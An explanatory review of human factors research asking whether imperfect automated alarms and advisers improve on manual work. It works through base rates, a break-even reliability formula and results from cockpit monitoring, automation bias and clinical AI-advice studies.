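# Does imperfect automation improve performance over fully manual work? Evidence from monitoring, driving and air traffic control studies

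## What is compared, and how an imperfect aid is scored

Many jobs involve watching for rare events. Pilots watch engine gauges, air traffic controllers watch for aircraft on converging paths, and drivers watch the car in front. Engineers have built automated aids for all of these tasks. These alarms, detectors and advisory programs point out events or recommend responses, but they sometimes miss an event, raise a false alarm or give wrong advice. Since at least the early 1990s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have asked how such mistakes affect the people using the aids, and whether those people would perform better without them.

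An operator might have to watch four gauges and press a button whenever a needle enters its red zone. On Monday the operator has only the gauges. On Tuesday the gauges are just as accurate, but there is also a buzzer that usually sounds when a needle is in the red, though it sometimes misses an event or gives a false alarm. The buzzer helps the operator catch some events that would have been missed on Monday. But the operator may also look at the gauges less, and so miss an event that Monday's routine checking would have caught. It is hard to guess in advance which effect is larger.

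The buzzer is an imperfect aid: an automated detector, alarm or adviser that is sometimes wrong while the person remains responsible for the task.

### The manual baseline

The manual baseline is how well people perform the same task, on the same events, without an automated aid. If the gauge needles jump into the red in one condition and creep up in the other, that may explain the difference in scores. Operators also need the same raw data in both conditions, meaning the gauges, radar picture or road view from which a person could judge without the aid. Any concurrent task, such as steering a simulated aircraft while watching the gauges, must also match, because a buzzer that helps little when watching the gauges is the only task may help a lot when there is another.

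In *Separation Management*, a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) counted only studies that met four conditions from an earlier review. The person must have all the necessary raw data, and the aid must have no information that the person lacks. The experiment must include a condition with raw data and no aid, and at least one with an aid that errs. The published account must give enough detail to work out how often the aid was right. Finally, people must have met the aid's errors in training, or at least know that it makes them, so that their expectations are not badly wrong.

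Few experiments fully meet these conditions. Of the sixteen studies in the earlier review, Rein and colleagues excluded four because the manual condition was not comparable enough to the aided one, and three more because they compared manual work only with an average over several aids of different quality. The first condition also narrows the question. A car radar that works in fog gives the driver new information as well as a warning, and any benefit may come more from the information than from the automated judgment.

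Research on AI advice follows the same principle. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) holds that researchers must compare joint decisions with human decisions that the advice has not influenced. Studies often get both from the same people, who judge each case alone, see the advice, and then decide again. This method shows in which cases people change their minds, but when a person and the AI agreed from the start, it cannot show whether the person relied on the advice. Because everyone has to examine the raw data before the advice appears, it also cannot show what happens when people stop examining the data because they have an aid.

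### Hits, misses and the rarity of real events

A detector's verdict on any case has one of four outcomes.

| | Real event | No event |
|---|---|---|
| Aid alerts | Hit | False alarm |
| Aid is silent | Miss | Correct rejection |

Four rates follow from the counts:

- Reliability = (hits + correct rejections) / all cases
- Hit rate = hits / (hits + misses)
- False alarm rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections)
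- Positive predictive value = hits / (hits + false alarms)

Reliability is the share of all cases that the aid judges correctly. The hit rate is the share of real events that trigger an alert, and the false alarm rate is the share of non-events that do. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are true, the figure that matters to someone who has just heard one. It depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all cases in which the event occurs.

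Suppose an aid judges 1,000 cases, of which 10 are real events, with a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%. On average, it will produce 9.5 hits and 0.5 misses among the events, and 49.5 false alarms and 940.5 correct rejections among the 990 non-events. Its reliability is (9.5 + 940.5) / 1,000, or 95%. But only 9.5 of its 59 alerts are true, so its positive predictive value is about 16%. A device that never alerted would be 99% reliable, because it would be right about all 990 non-events.

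So few alerts are true mainly because real events are rare, not because the aid is especially poor. If 100 of the 1,000 cases were real events, the same detector would give 95 hits and 45 false alarms, and 68% of its alerts would be true. At the original base rate of 1%, a designer who wanted half of the alerts to be true, at the same hit rate, would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to just under 1%. Raising the threshold at which the aid alerts would reduce false alarms, but it would also reduce hits unless the aid's sensitivity (d′), its underlying ability to tell events from non-events, improved too. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* explains that car collisions are so rare that even a sensitive alarm with few false alarms will mostly sound when no collision is coming.

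Air traffic control has a real case very close to the invented one. A conflict is a pair of aircraft predicted to come closer than the required separation, and a conflict probe is software that detects conflicts minutes ahead and alerts the controller. Rein and colleagues calculated the rates for a US conflict probe from tests on about 11,000 encounters in recorded Chicago traffic, with the flight tracks shifted in time. An encounter was any pair of aircraft that came within 30 nautical miles horizontally and 5,000 feet vertically. With improved settings, the probe had a hit rate of 98.9%, a false alarm rate of 5.3% and a reliability of 94.8%, and 24.5% of its alerts were true. These figures imply that fewer than 2% of the encounters were conflicts.

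They also show how much measured reliability depends on which events the analyst counts. Two aircraft 24 miles apart would not worry a controller, so an aid's silence about them arguably should not count as a success. When Rein and colleagues left out all the correct rejections, the measured reliability of the same software on the same traffic fell from 95% to 24%. The sensible figure lies somewhere between, and only controllers can say which encounters should count. The experiments that researchers have pooled also vary in this respect. Some report no correct rejections, while in others they make up as much as 95% of events. Two aids described as "80% reliable" may therefore perform very differently.

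### What people do with an aid

The aid's errors only sometimes lead to errors by the person. An omission error is a failure to respond to an event because the aid did not announce it, such as when a buzzer fails and the operator overlooks a gauge needle in the red. A commission error is following the aid's wrong advice even though other available information contradicts it. For example, the aid might report a fault on a gauge that plainly reads normal, and the operator responds anyway.

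In *Automation*, a final report to NASA on work with cockpit-like tasks, Skitka points out an asymmetry between omission and commission errors. People without an aid can still overlook events, but they can't follow an aid's wrong advice, so researchers can compare only omissions directly across the two conditions. For commission errors, the comparison to look for is how often unaided people handled the same event correctly.

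Compliance and reliance describe the responses to an alert and to its absence. Compliance is acting when the aid alerts. Reliance is holding back, and attending to other work, while the aid is silent. The distinction goes back to *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), an experiment that suggested that users' trust in a warning system may have these two dimensions. In principle an operator who hears many false alarms has reason to comply less, and an operator who discovers many misses has reason to rely less. Neither response is an error in itself. (Papers on AI advice use "over-reliance" more loosely, for the adoption of any wrong advice.)

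Complacency means checking an automated task too seldom, which leads operators to miss the aid's failures or detect them late. Judging how often is enough requires a standard, because an operator with a very reliable alarm can sensibly check the gauges less often and will occasionally miss something as a result. A single missed failure therefore does not prove complacency.

Automation bias is relying on an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. It can lead to omission errors, when a person assumes all is well because the aid gives no alert, and to commission errors, when a person accepts an alert or recommendation without checking it.

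### The accounting rule

Whether the aid helps overall is a matter of adding up. Call every scored case an event, and let r be the share of events on which the aid is right. Let a be the person's accuracy on those events when working with the aid, and b the person's accuracy on the events where the aid is wrong. Then

aided accuracy = r·a + (1 − r)·b

People in the manual condition never meet the aid, but the experimenter can still sort their events into the same two groups. Call their accuracy m1 on the events that the aid gets right and m2 on the events that it gets wrong. Then

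manual accuracy = r·m1 + (1 − r)·m2

Subtract the second from the first, and the aid helps when

r(a − m1) > (1 − r)(m2 − b)

On the left is the gain where the aid is right, and on the right the loss where it is wrong, each in proportion to how often it arises. Setting the two sides equal and solving for r gives the break-even reliability, or crossover point, at which aided performance equals the manual baseline:

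r* = (m2 − b) / [(a − m1) + (m2 − b)]

Some invented numbers show how it behaves.

| Invented case | m1 | a | m2 | b | Break-even r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary operator | 80% | 95% | 80% | 50% | 67% |
| The aid fails on events that are hard for people too | 80% | 95% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Very skilled operator | 95% | 98% | 95% | 80% | 83% |

In the first row, an aid that is right 90% of the time raises accuracy from 80% to 90.5%. An aid that is right 60% of the time lowers it to 77%, if a and b stay the same. The break-even reliability is much lower in the second row, because the person would often have failed anyway on the events where the aid fails. It is higher in the third row, because there is so little left to gain. No single break-even figure can therefore hold for every task, and the figure of about 70% from one pooling of experiments should be read as an average.

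The formula does not apply in two cases. An aid helps at any reliability above zero if people do better with it than without it when it is right, and no worse when it is wrong. If people do worse with the aid when it is wrong and no better when it is right, only a perfect aid could avoid lowering performance.

In an experiment that scores only real events, r is the hit rate and false alarms are not counted. The rule covers only the aided task, so a benefit to a concurrent task needs a separate comparison. The values of a and b may also change with r, because an operator may well check a more reliable aid less, which lowers b. Wickens and Xu (2002), in *Automation Trust, Reliability and Attention*, reviewed the literature and found only a fairly weak link between an aid's reliability and either its benefits when it works or its costs when it fails. Fixed values are therefore a tolerable first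 approximation, but I would not claim more than that for any particular task.

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) derive an inequality equivalent to this rule and tabulate results from seven clinical studies in which clinicians judged first alone and then with AI advice. In one study, clinicians checked short endoscopy videos for potential bleeding, and the advice came from a simulated AI. The AI was right on 83% of the 5,149 judgments. The counts are as follows.

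| | AI right (4,297 judgments) | AI wrong (852 judgments) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 76.1% correct | 56.9% correct |
| Clinician with advice | 83.7% correct | 48.6% correct |
| Net change in correct judgments | +323 | −71 |

When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points, slightly more than it rose when the AI was right. But the AI was right about five times as often as it was wrong, so overall accuracy rose from 73% to 78%. With the same gain and loss per case, the break-even reliability would have been about 53%.

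In all seven studies the clinicians did better with advice than without it, but in only three did they also do better than the AI alone, a stricter test that Campagner and colleagues call synergy. A reader who saw only the second result might conclude that the advice had mostly failed.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found a similar result in legal review. It tested an AI assistant for people who check whether requests for a default judgment (a court ruling against a party that has not responded) meet the requirements. Reviewers adopted some wrong recommendations, but they gained more accuracy from the correct ones than they lost from the wrong ones.

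*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) measured both halves of the rule directly on 122 low-confidence items. Where the model was right, showing people its two candidate answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points over the unaided baseline. Where it was wrong, the change was +5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The paper interprets this asymmetry as a sign of overreliance. Under the accounting rule, the result looks more favorable, because accuracy clearly rose where the model was right and showed no demonstrated drop where it was wrong. People may often adopt a wrong answer without falling below the baseline if they would have got those items wrong anyway.

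### Studies that score only the failures

Many experiments on automation concentrate on aid-failure events, in which the aid fails to alert when it should, or gives a wrong alert or wrong advice, because these are the events that reveal complacency and automation bias. But a study that scores only these events measures only m2 − b. In the first invented case above, that difference is 30 percentage points, a large loss of accuracy. The loss is the same whether the aid is right 90% of the time and raises overall accuracy by 10.5 points, or right 60% of the time and lowers it by 3. Such a study cannot show whether the aid helps overall, because it doesn't measure r, a or m1.

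Some studies lack even m2. They report that people with an aid did far worse when it failed than when it worked, a difference of a − b. This difference does not show how much the aid harmed performance, because the failures may have come on events that unaided people would also have found hard. Conversely, a demonstration in which the aid never fails measures a − m1, which makes almost any aid look good.

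### When errors differ in cost

So far every error has counted the same, but in practice errors are seldom equally harmful. In the first invented case, at 90% reliability, the aid prevents 135 errors in every 1,000 events and adds 30. If the added errors are on average more than 4.5 times as harmful as the prevented ones, the aid increases total harm even though it reduces the number of errors. This could easily happen, for instance, if the aid handles routine faults well but fails on the unusual ones that do the most damage.

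Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, set out a method for weighing such differences when choosing whether a human or a machine should detect failures. It compares the expected value of each option, using its probabilities of misses and false alarms, the prior probability of a failure, and the harms and benefits of wrong and right decisions. The same reasoning can be used to compare the 95% reliable aid with the device that never alerts. Per 1,000 cases, that device produces 49.5 fewer false alarms than the aid but misses 9.5 more failures. If people simply act on each alert and otherwise do nothing, the aid is the better choice whenever a miss is more than about 5.2 times as harmful as a false alarm. The aid is therefore better when a miss means a wrecked engine and a false alarm means only a needless glance at a gauge, because the ratio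 of harms is then far higher than 5.2.

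## Engine monitoring with automation that catches 88% of malfunctions

In the early 1990s, psychologists at the Catholic University of America tested people in a position like that of the operator with four gauges. Participants monitored a simulated cockpit while software handled most of the engine malfunctions, and the researchers counted how many of the rest the participants caught. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) presented the result as the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Later researchers have often reused the task.

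Participants did three tasks at once on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the center of a window (tracking). They switched pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at a set level (fuel management). They were also responsible for four engine gauges, whose pointers normally wavered around the middle of the scale. In a malfunction, a pointer began to waver around a different point. Only the gauges ever had automation.

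*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier technical report, describes the first of the two experiments in detail. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. When the automation detected one, a red light came on and the software corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key before the gauge reset. Participants knew the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch what it missed. But the experimenters also told them to focus on tracking and fuel management, since the gauges were automated.

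Twenty-four adults each worked for two hours in total. For some, the automation caught a constant share of malfunctions, either 14 out of 16 (87.5%) or 9 out of 16 (56.25%). For the others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. (A 2010 review incorrectly gives the lower level as 52%.) In the last 20 minutes, the experimenters turned the automation off to simulate a catastrophic failure.

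People whose automation had constant reliability detected about 33% of its failures, while those whose automation varied in reliability detected about 82%. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every later block. When the automation stopped working entirely, the constant-reliability group improved but never matched the other group.

Parasuraman and colleagues could rule out several simple explanations. Both groups had detected malfunctions at similar, high rates when they practiced without automation. They responded equally fast, and the group that caught more failures did no worse at tracking or fuel management. More surprisingly, within the constant group it made no significant difference whether the automation caught 56% or 87.5% of malfunctions. The important factor was that its performance never changed. Parasuraman and colleagues favored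 the explanation that people whose device always performs the same way form a view of it early and stop revising it.

### Competition from the other tasks

In the second experiment, monitoring the gauges was the only task, and people detected nearly all of the automation's failures regardless of its reliability. The pointers were therefore easy enough to read.

When operators had three tasks, their attention moved to the two manual ones. The joystick task rewards constant watching because the target drifts as soon as the operator stops correcting it, while a glance at the gauges usually turns up nothing. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it, so the 1993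 result is not just due to testing people who had never flown.

Because the tasks compete with each other, automating one can also improve performance on another. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, 24 young adults did all three tasks by hand, except during some ten-minute blocks when the software took over one of them. When it took over tracking or fuel management, people detected gauge malfunctions faster. They also detected slightly more of them, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. The benefit faded with practice.

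A larger experiment also found an effect of workload. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people supervise several automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. People detected fewer failures when the workload was high, but a display's reliability made little difference.

Ordinary learning about where attention is useful may be enough to explain complacency, without any special attitude toward the automation. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (Farrell and Lewandowsky, 2000) describes a computer model built from simple connected units that learn from experience. The model reproduced the basic complacency effect, along with the effects of varying reliability, varying task complexity and returning manual control to the operator from time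 to time.

### Can it be rational to check rarely?

If so, "complacency" may be the wrong word. Moray and Inagaki argued in *Attention and complacency* (2000) that even the best possible schedule of checks will miss some events, so a person is complacent only if they check less often than an ideal operator would. To call behavior complacent, they wrote, is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*), when the fault may lie in the system's design.

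In the cockpit task, a failure stays visible for ten seconds, so an operator who checked all the gauges every ten seconds, or 60 times per block, would see every one. About one check in four would find a malfunction without automation, when there are 16 to find per block, but only one in 30 would with automation that is 87.5% reliable, which leaves two. An operator using that automation who checked every 30 seconds would make 40 fewer checks per block and catch about a third of the remaining failures, close to what the constant group managed, but would miss one or two per block. Whether that is sensible depends on how much tracking suffers during the extra checks, and the instructions, if anything, favored tracking.

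But this defense does not fit all of the 1993 results. People with constant 56% reliability had seven failures to find in each block, and did no better than those who had two. People with varying reliability caught far more failures without any measurable loss on the other tasks, so the constant group could probably have checked more without doing much worse on those tasks. The groups were small, though, so a modest loss could have gone unnoticed.

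In *Considering Subjective Trust and Monitoring Behavior in Assessing Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) repeated the experiment with an eye tracker to see where people were looking. They assigned six people to each of four conditions: constant high reliability, constant low reliability, alternating reliability starting high, and alternating reliability starting low. As before, each person worked through twelve ten-minute blocks.

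The constant-high group again detected the fewest failures. Having fewer to find does not fully explain this, since the groups with varying reliability did better even in blocks where their automation was equally reliable. But the constant-low group now did about as well as the groups with varying reliability, whereas in the original experiment it had done as badly as the constant-high group. Bagheri and Jamieson suspected that their procedure differed from the original, because they did not have all its details. With six people per condition, the different result could also be due to chance. The replication seems to weaken the claim that the consistency of reliability matters and its level does not.

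Eye-movement recordings showed that the constant-high group left longer gaps between looks at the gauges than any other group, and longer gaps went with fewer detections (a correlation of −0.57). The group's gaps lengthened over the first three blocks, then shortened toward those of the other groups. If long exposure to reliable automation made people complacent, the gaps should have kept growing. The group also did not report significantly more trust in the automation, although the test had little power to detect a difference. If anything, they were the least confident in their own monitoring. Nobody told participants when they had missed a failure, so some may have suspected they were missing them and begun to check more.

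In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson then compared the recorded behavior with a model's best checking strategy, which is the same whatever the automation's reliability. By that standard, the constant-high group monitored inefficiently, which counts against the view that their rare checks were optimal. But their monitoring became more efficient over time. The evidence seems to me a better fit for people who began by checking too little and slowly corrected themselves than for people who became steadily more careless.

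### What the 33% leaves out

Even if the constant group checked too little, they may still have done better with the automation than without it. The 33% is the share they caught of only those malfunctions that the automation missed. It corresponds to b in the accounting rule, which is accuracy where the aid is wrong.

Reliability, r, is known exactly, and it is a hit rate because only real malfunctions count here. The software corrected every fault it detected, so accuracy where the aid was right, a, was 100%. Applying the average detection rates to each condition gives rough totals.

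| Condition | Corrected by the automation | Share of the rest that people caught | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, high | 87.5% | 33% | 92% |
| Constant, low | 56.25% | 33% | 71% |
| Varying (average) | 71.9% | 82% | 95% |

When the automation was highly reliable, people caught only a third of the malfunctions it missed, but together they and the automation caught about 92% of all malfunctions. Automation of varying reliability left more than twice as many malfunctions to the person, but the combined detection rate was slightly higher. The 1992 report also found better combined performance with varying reliability than with constant reliability, particularly after the automation shut down.

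The manual baseline is missing. If unaided people doing all three tasks would have caught 80% of malfunctions, then with b at 33% the break-even reliability would be about 70%, so the high-reliability automation would have improved detection and the low-reliability automation would have worsened it. If unaided people would have caught 95%, the break-even reliability would be about 93%, and both would have worsened detection.

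We can't tell from the experiment which is nearer the truth. The manual practice lasted only ten minutes and came before the two hours of testing. The final 20 minutes had no working automation, but people began them expecting the software to handle most malfunctions, so neither period is a fair manual condition. Rein and colleagues left the experiment out of their pooled analysis for this reason. The experiment is good evidence that steady automation can make people worse at catching its failures, but not that such automation lowers performance overall.

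### Follow-ups at other levels of reliability

Several later studies did compare how well people detected failures under automation and under manual monitoring. May and colleagues (1993) varied the automation's reliability. People caught more of its failures when it failed more often, but even at low reliability they caught a smaller share than people who monitored by hand. In *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had the automation fail once in a half-hour session. People doing all three tasks were worse at detecting this failure than at detecting malfunctions under manual control. They were also more likely to catch it in the first ten minutes than in the last ten.

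These studies supply the difference m2 − b, which is positive because people with automation do worse on the events that it misses. But a single failure in a session barely affects a count of all malfunctions. The same holds for an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo (2007), summarized in *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014). People flew a simulated aircraft by hand in three sessions of about 100 minutes each, while a system that was 87%, 98% or 99.7% reliable found and fixed faults on other displays. As the system's reliability increased, people detected fewer of its failures and responded more slowly.

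Out of 1,000 faults, however, an 87% reliable system leaves 130 to the person and a 99.7% reliable one leaves three. Suppose that the person with the better system catches none of those three. The person with the worse system would have to catch more than 127 of the 130 to end up with a better total. A fall in the detection of failures can thus look alarming while the number of faults that nobody catches is also falling. (It may still matter a great deal if the three are the dangerous ones.)

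### Alarms from 69% to 94% reliability, against manual work

Onnasch and colleagues compared manual monitoring with monitoring aided by an alert. They used a newer version of the same simulated cockpit, with the same three tasks and 16 malfunctions per ten-minute block. Sixty-five engineering students, 13 in each of five groups, worked for three blocks. One group monitored the gauges without an alert. The other four had a red alert that announced 68.75%, 75%, 87.5% or 93.75% of the malfunctions and never gave a false alarm. Unlike the 1993 automation, the alert did not correct malfunctions, so participants still had to find the faulty gauge and press the key.

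An earlier conference paper on the same experiment, *Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems* (2012), also reports how many malfunctions people caught that the alarm had missed. Tracking error is the average distance from the target, so lower is better.

| Alarm reliability | All malfunctions detected | Alarm's misses detected | Tracking error, first block | Tracking error, last block |
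|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 73.2% | – | 131.8 | 124.6 |
| 68.75% | 90.7% | 74.9% | 117.6 | 126.9 |
| 75% | 92.5% | 70.5% | 136.1 | 126.8 |
| 87.5% | 93.3% | 57.7% | 144.6 | 127.6 |
| 93.75% | 95.8% | 51.3% | 137.8 | 129.6 |

All four groups with an alarm detected significantly more malfunctions than the manual group, but they did not differ significantly from one another. The third column shows the familiar pattern in which people with more reliable alarms catch fewer of the malfunctions the alarm misses. This trend was not statistically significant either, and the result for the most reliable alarm is based on only 39 misses, three per person.

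Scoring only the malfunctions that an alarm missed would make the most reliable alarm look like the worst. The accounting rule shows that it was not, because the rule also counts the malfunctions that the alarm announced. The figures imply that people responded to about 98% or more of those, while the manual group found 73% of all malfunctions. If the malfunctions that the alarm missed were no harder to detect than the others, then for every 1,000 malfunctions the 93.75% reliable alarm added about 240 detections where it worked and lost about 14 where it failed. For the 87.5% reliable alarm, the figures are about 220 and 19. The least reliable alarm seems to have lost no detections, because people caught the malfunctions it missed about as often as the manual group caught malfunctions in general.

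If the manual baseline of 73% also held for the 1993 experiment, the highly reliable automation there would have raised the total by nearly 20 percentage points, and the 56% reliable automation would have lowered it by two or three. This comparison is rough because the 1993 participants worked four times as long and were told to focus on the other tasks, while Onnasch and colleagues told theirs that all three tasks were equally important. The alarm's design may also matter, because people who have to find and reset the faulty gauge after each alert keep returning to the gauges, whereas the 1993 software did everything unless it failed. Any of these differences could help explain why people here caught between half and three-quarters of the alarm's misses, compared with a third of the automation's misses in the 1993 constant group.

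The alarms did not clearly improve performance on the other two tasks. The groups did not differ in fuel management. In tracking, the 68.75% group began with the smallest error and got worse, while every other group improved. By the last block, all five groups were about equal. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that tracking demanded so much continuous attention that people were already performing as well as they could.

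Eye tracking showed that the groups with the two most reliable alarms spent relatively little time looking at the gauges, and this stayed constant across the blocks. The 75% group looked at them somewhat more, also at a constant level. The 68.75% group, like the manual group, looked at the gauges more and more as the session went on, and took this time mainly from the tracking task. The extra looking happened while the alarm was silent, as one would expect if misses reduce reliance without affecting compliance. People seem to have judged their alarm's reliability reasonably well. Their average estimates for the four alarms were 67%, 72%, 80% and 87%, close to the truth for the two least reliable alarms and too low for the two most reliable.

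Onnasch and colleagues take the behavior of the 68.75% group as support for the view that an alarm stops being helpful at around 70% reliability. The group gave the gauges as much attention as people with no alarm, so the alarm saved them no effort. I find this view hard to reconcile with the performance data. With the same attention, the group detected 91% of malfunctions instead of 73%, and its tracking was better than the manual group's in the first block and about equal in the last. The alarm was still helpful because it prevented two-thirds of the misses. A stronger form of their concern is that people might not be able to sustain the effort. The session took only 30 minutes, and people who have to compensate for a poor alarm through a whole shift might tire and start to miss more.

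The result is also limited because the automation gave no false alarms. Operators who hear only true alerts have every reason to respond to all of them, and the large gain in detection depends on that response. False alarms would give people a reason to ignore some alerts, although they can be easier to recognize as errors than misses are, because they draw attention to the display that can disprove them. In the experiment by Foroughi and colleagues, people failed to notice the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms.

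## A flight-task aid that was right on 88 of 100 events

Unlike the alarms that Onnasch and colleagues tested, the aid in an earlier experiment not only missed events but also gave wrong directions. *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, compared students who had this aid with students who did the same simulated flight task by hand. Skitka also described the method and results in the final report to NASA. On the events where the aid failed, people who had it did much worse than people without it, but they got more of the 100 events right in total.

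### The task and the aid

Eighty undergraduates took part, half of them with the aid. Three of the screen's four quadrants were the same for everyone. In the first, participants used a joystick to keep a moving target lined up with a symbol for their own aircraft, which took the most constant attention. In the second, a square moved across a map, and whenever it reached a red or blue triangle (a waypoint), they pressed the button of that color, as if radioing their position. The third had four gauges. If one gauge entered a red zone, they pressed its button, and if three did so at once, they pressed a reset button instead. Any gauge they failed to deal with returned to normal after ten seconds.

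The last quarter of the screen showed the aid's messages, with event alerts and instructions for responding. The manual group received no messages.

Each person flew eight flights of just over eight minutes, with 100 events across the flights, or about one every 40 seconds. Of these events, 56 involved a single gauge, 22 involved three gauges and 22 were waypoints. The aid gave correct directions on 88 events. It failed to announce six, and on another six it directed an action that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters spread both kinds of failure evenly over the three kinds of event. The aid was therefore 88% reliable, not counting correct rejections, the long stretches when all was normal and the aid was rightly silent.

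The experimenters warned the aided group that the aid could miss events and give faulty information, and told them that the instruments (the gauges and map) were always accurate. Everyone in the group still remembered at the end that the instruments were accurate. So when the aid and the instruments disagreed, people had good reason to believe the instruments.

### Results

The table shows how many events each group handled correctly on average. Skitka reports the totals, the scores on the 88 events and the aided group's errors on the other twelve. The other figures are calculated from these by subtraction.

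| Events | Number | With the aid | By hand | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 88 | 83.03 (94%) | 71.85 (82%) | +11.18 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.56 (59%) | 5.82 (97%) | −2.26 |
| Aid gave wrong directions | 6 | 2.08 (35%) | 6.01 (100%) | −3.93 |
| All | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

People with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for people without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directions. Nearly half followed five or six, and only one followed none.

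The manual group's score of 6.01 out of six amounts to full marks, with the extra 0.01 due to rounding. On events where the aid reported trouble on a normal gauge, people working without it only had to leave the gauge alone.

Overall, the aided group did better by five events. The difference was statistically significant, but not by much. Skitka's test result implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 9.4 events.

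The manual group scored 97% on the six silent events but only 82% on the 88 where the aid was right, even though it had no aid in either case. Scoring may explain part of the gap. On the silent events, Skitka counted any response as a catch, even a wrong one, because it showed that the person had noticed something. On the other 88, only correct responses counted. The mix of events also differed, as single gauges made up 52 of the 88 but only two of the six. Neither difference obviously favors one group over the other.

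The aid did not clearly help with anything else. Tracking was no better with it, and Onnasch and colleagues later found the same with their alarms. The groups with and without the aid found the task equally difficult and reported the same effort. Skitka concluded that the aid had not freed enough attention to improve tracking.

### Why people followed it

In an interview in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), Skitka offered several explanations. People like shortcuts, and the aid provides one. They also tend to put in less effort when they share a job with others, and may treat a computer as a teammate. They may also defer to it as an authority that knows more than they do.

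Skitka's questionnaire gives some support to the idea of shared responsibility. Aided participants who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). Those who believed the aid made them more accurate also made more errors of both kinds. Self-reported effort was not significantly correlated with either kind of error, so the people who made the most errors did not feel they were trying less hard.

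On average, people underestimated the aid. They thought it announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its directions were right, but both figures were 94%. People who thought it gave more wrong directions made significantly fewer errors. Those who thought it missed more events also made fewer errors, but this relationship was not significant.

The correlations are consistent with each other, because people who thought the aid was better made more errors with it. The NASA report interprets this result backwards, as a sign that the people who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, and so finds the correlations contradictory. But the correlations come from only 39 people, who gave their answers after the task. Doubt about the aid may have made people check the instruments, or people who checked the instruments may have caught more of the aid's mistakes and come to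 doubt it.

### Gains and losses under the accounting rule

The calculations below use Skitka's means but do not appear in the NASA report. Reliability, r, is 0.88. Where the aid was right, people with it were 94.35% accurate (a) and people without it were 81.65% accurate (m1). Over the twelve events where it failed, accuracy was 47.0% with the aid (b) and 98.6% without it (m2). For every 100 events, then,

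gain where the aid was right = 88 × (94.35% − 81.65%) = 11.2 events

loss where the aid was wrong = 12 × (98.6% − 47.0%) = 6.2 events

Each failure lowered accuracy about four times as much as each success raised it. The aid still improved accuracy overall because it was right more than seven times as often as it was wrong.

People with the aid, however, scored little better than the aid alone. Someone who obeyed every message and did nothing else would have scored 88, and the aided group averaged 88.67. On average, they handled 5.6 of the aid's twelve failures correctly, but got five events wrong on which the aid was right. If they had handled the failures as well as the manual group did, they would have scored about 95.

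#### If the errors are not equally harmful

The gain is about 1.8 times the loss, so the aid's advantage disappears if an error on an aid-failure event is about 1.8 times as harmful as an error on any other event.

In the experiment, an error was only a missing or mistaken button press. In a real cockpit, the added errors could easily be the more harmful ones, because 3.9 of the 6.2 were actions that the instruments contradicted. If only these wrong actions deserve extra weight, they need to be about 2.3 times as harmful as the other errors to cancel the gain.

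Some wrong actions clearly pass that mark. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which pilots, using displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, received a false message that an engine was on fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, although the experimenters had reminded them before the flight that there were five other indicators of an engine fire, and the pilots agreed on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose one. In another study it mentions, 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists.

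Shutting down a healthy engine is far worse than forgetting to report a waypoint. But these pilot studies measured what happened at a single critical moment. They show how serious the loss can be when an aid is wrong, but not how often such a loss would occur or how many other errors the same aid would prevent.

#### If the aid were less reliable

With the same four accuracies, the break-even reliability is

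r* = 51.6 / (12.7 + 51.6) = 80%

People using an aid that was right on 80 of the 100 events would thus do no better than people working by hand. This figure is less certain than the others because it assumes that people would treat a less accurate aid the same way.

People who noticed more failures might check the instruments more, which would lower the break-even point. Or they might start to second-guess correct messages, which would raise it. The correlations with perceived reliability suggest that at least some people would become more careful. The engine-monitoring experiments gave mixed results on whether people catch a larger share of failures when the automation is less reliable.

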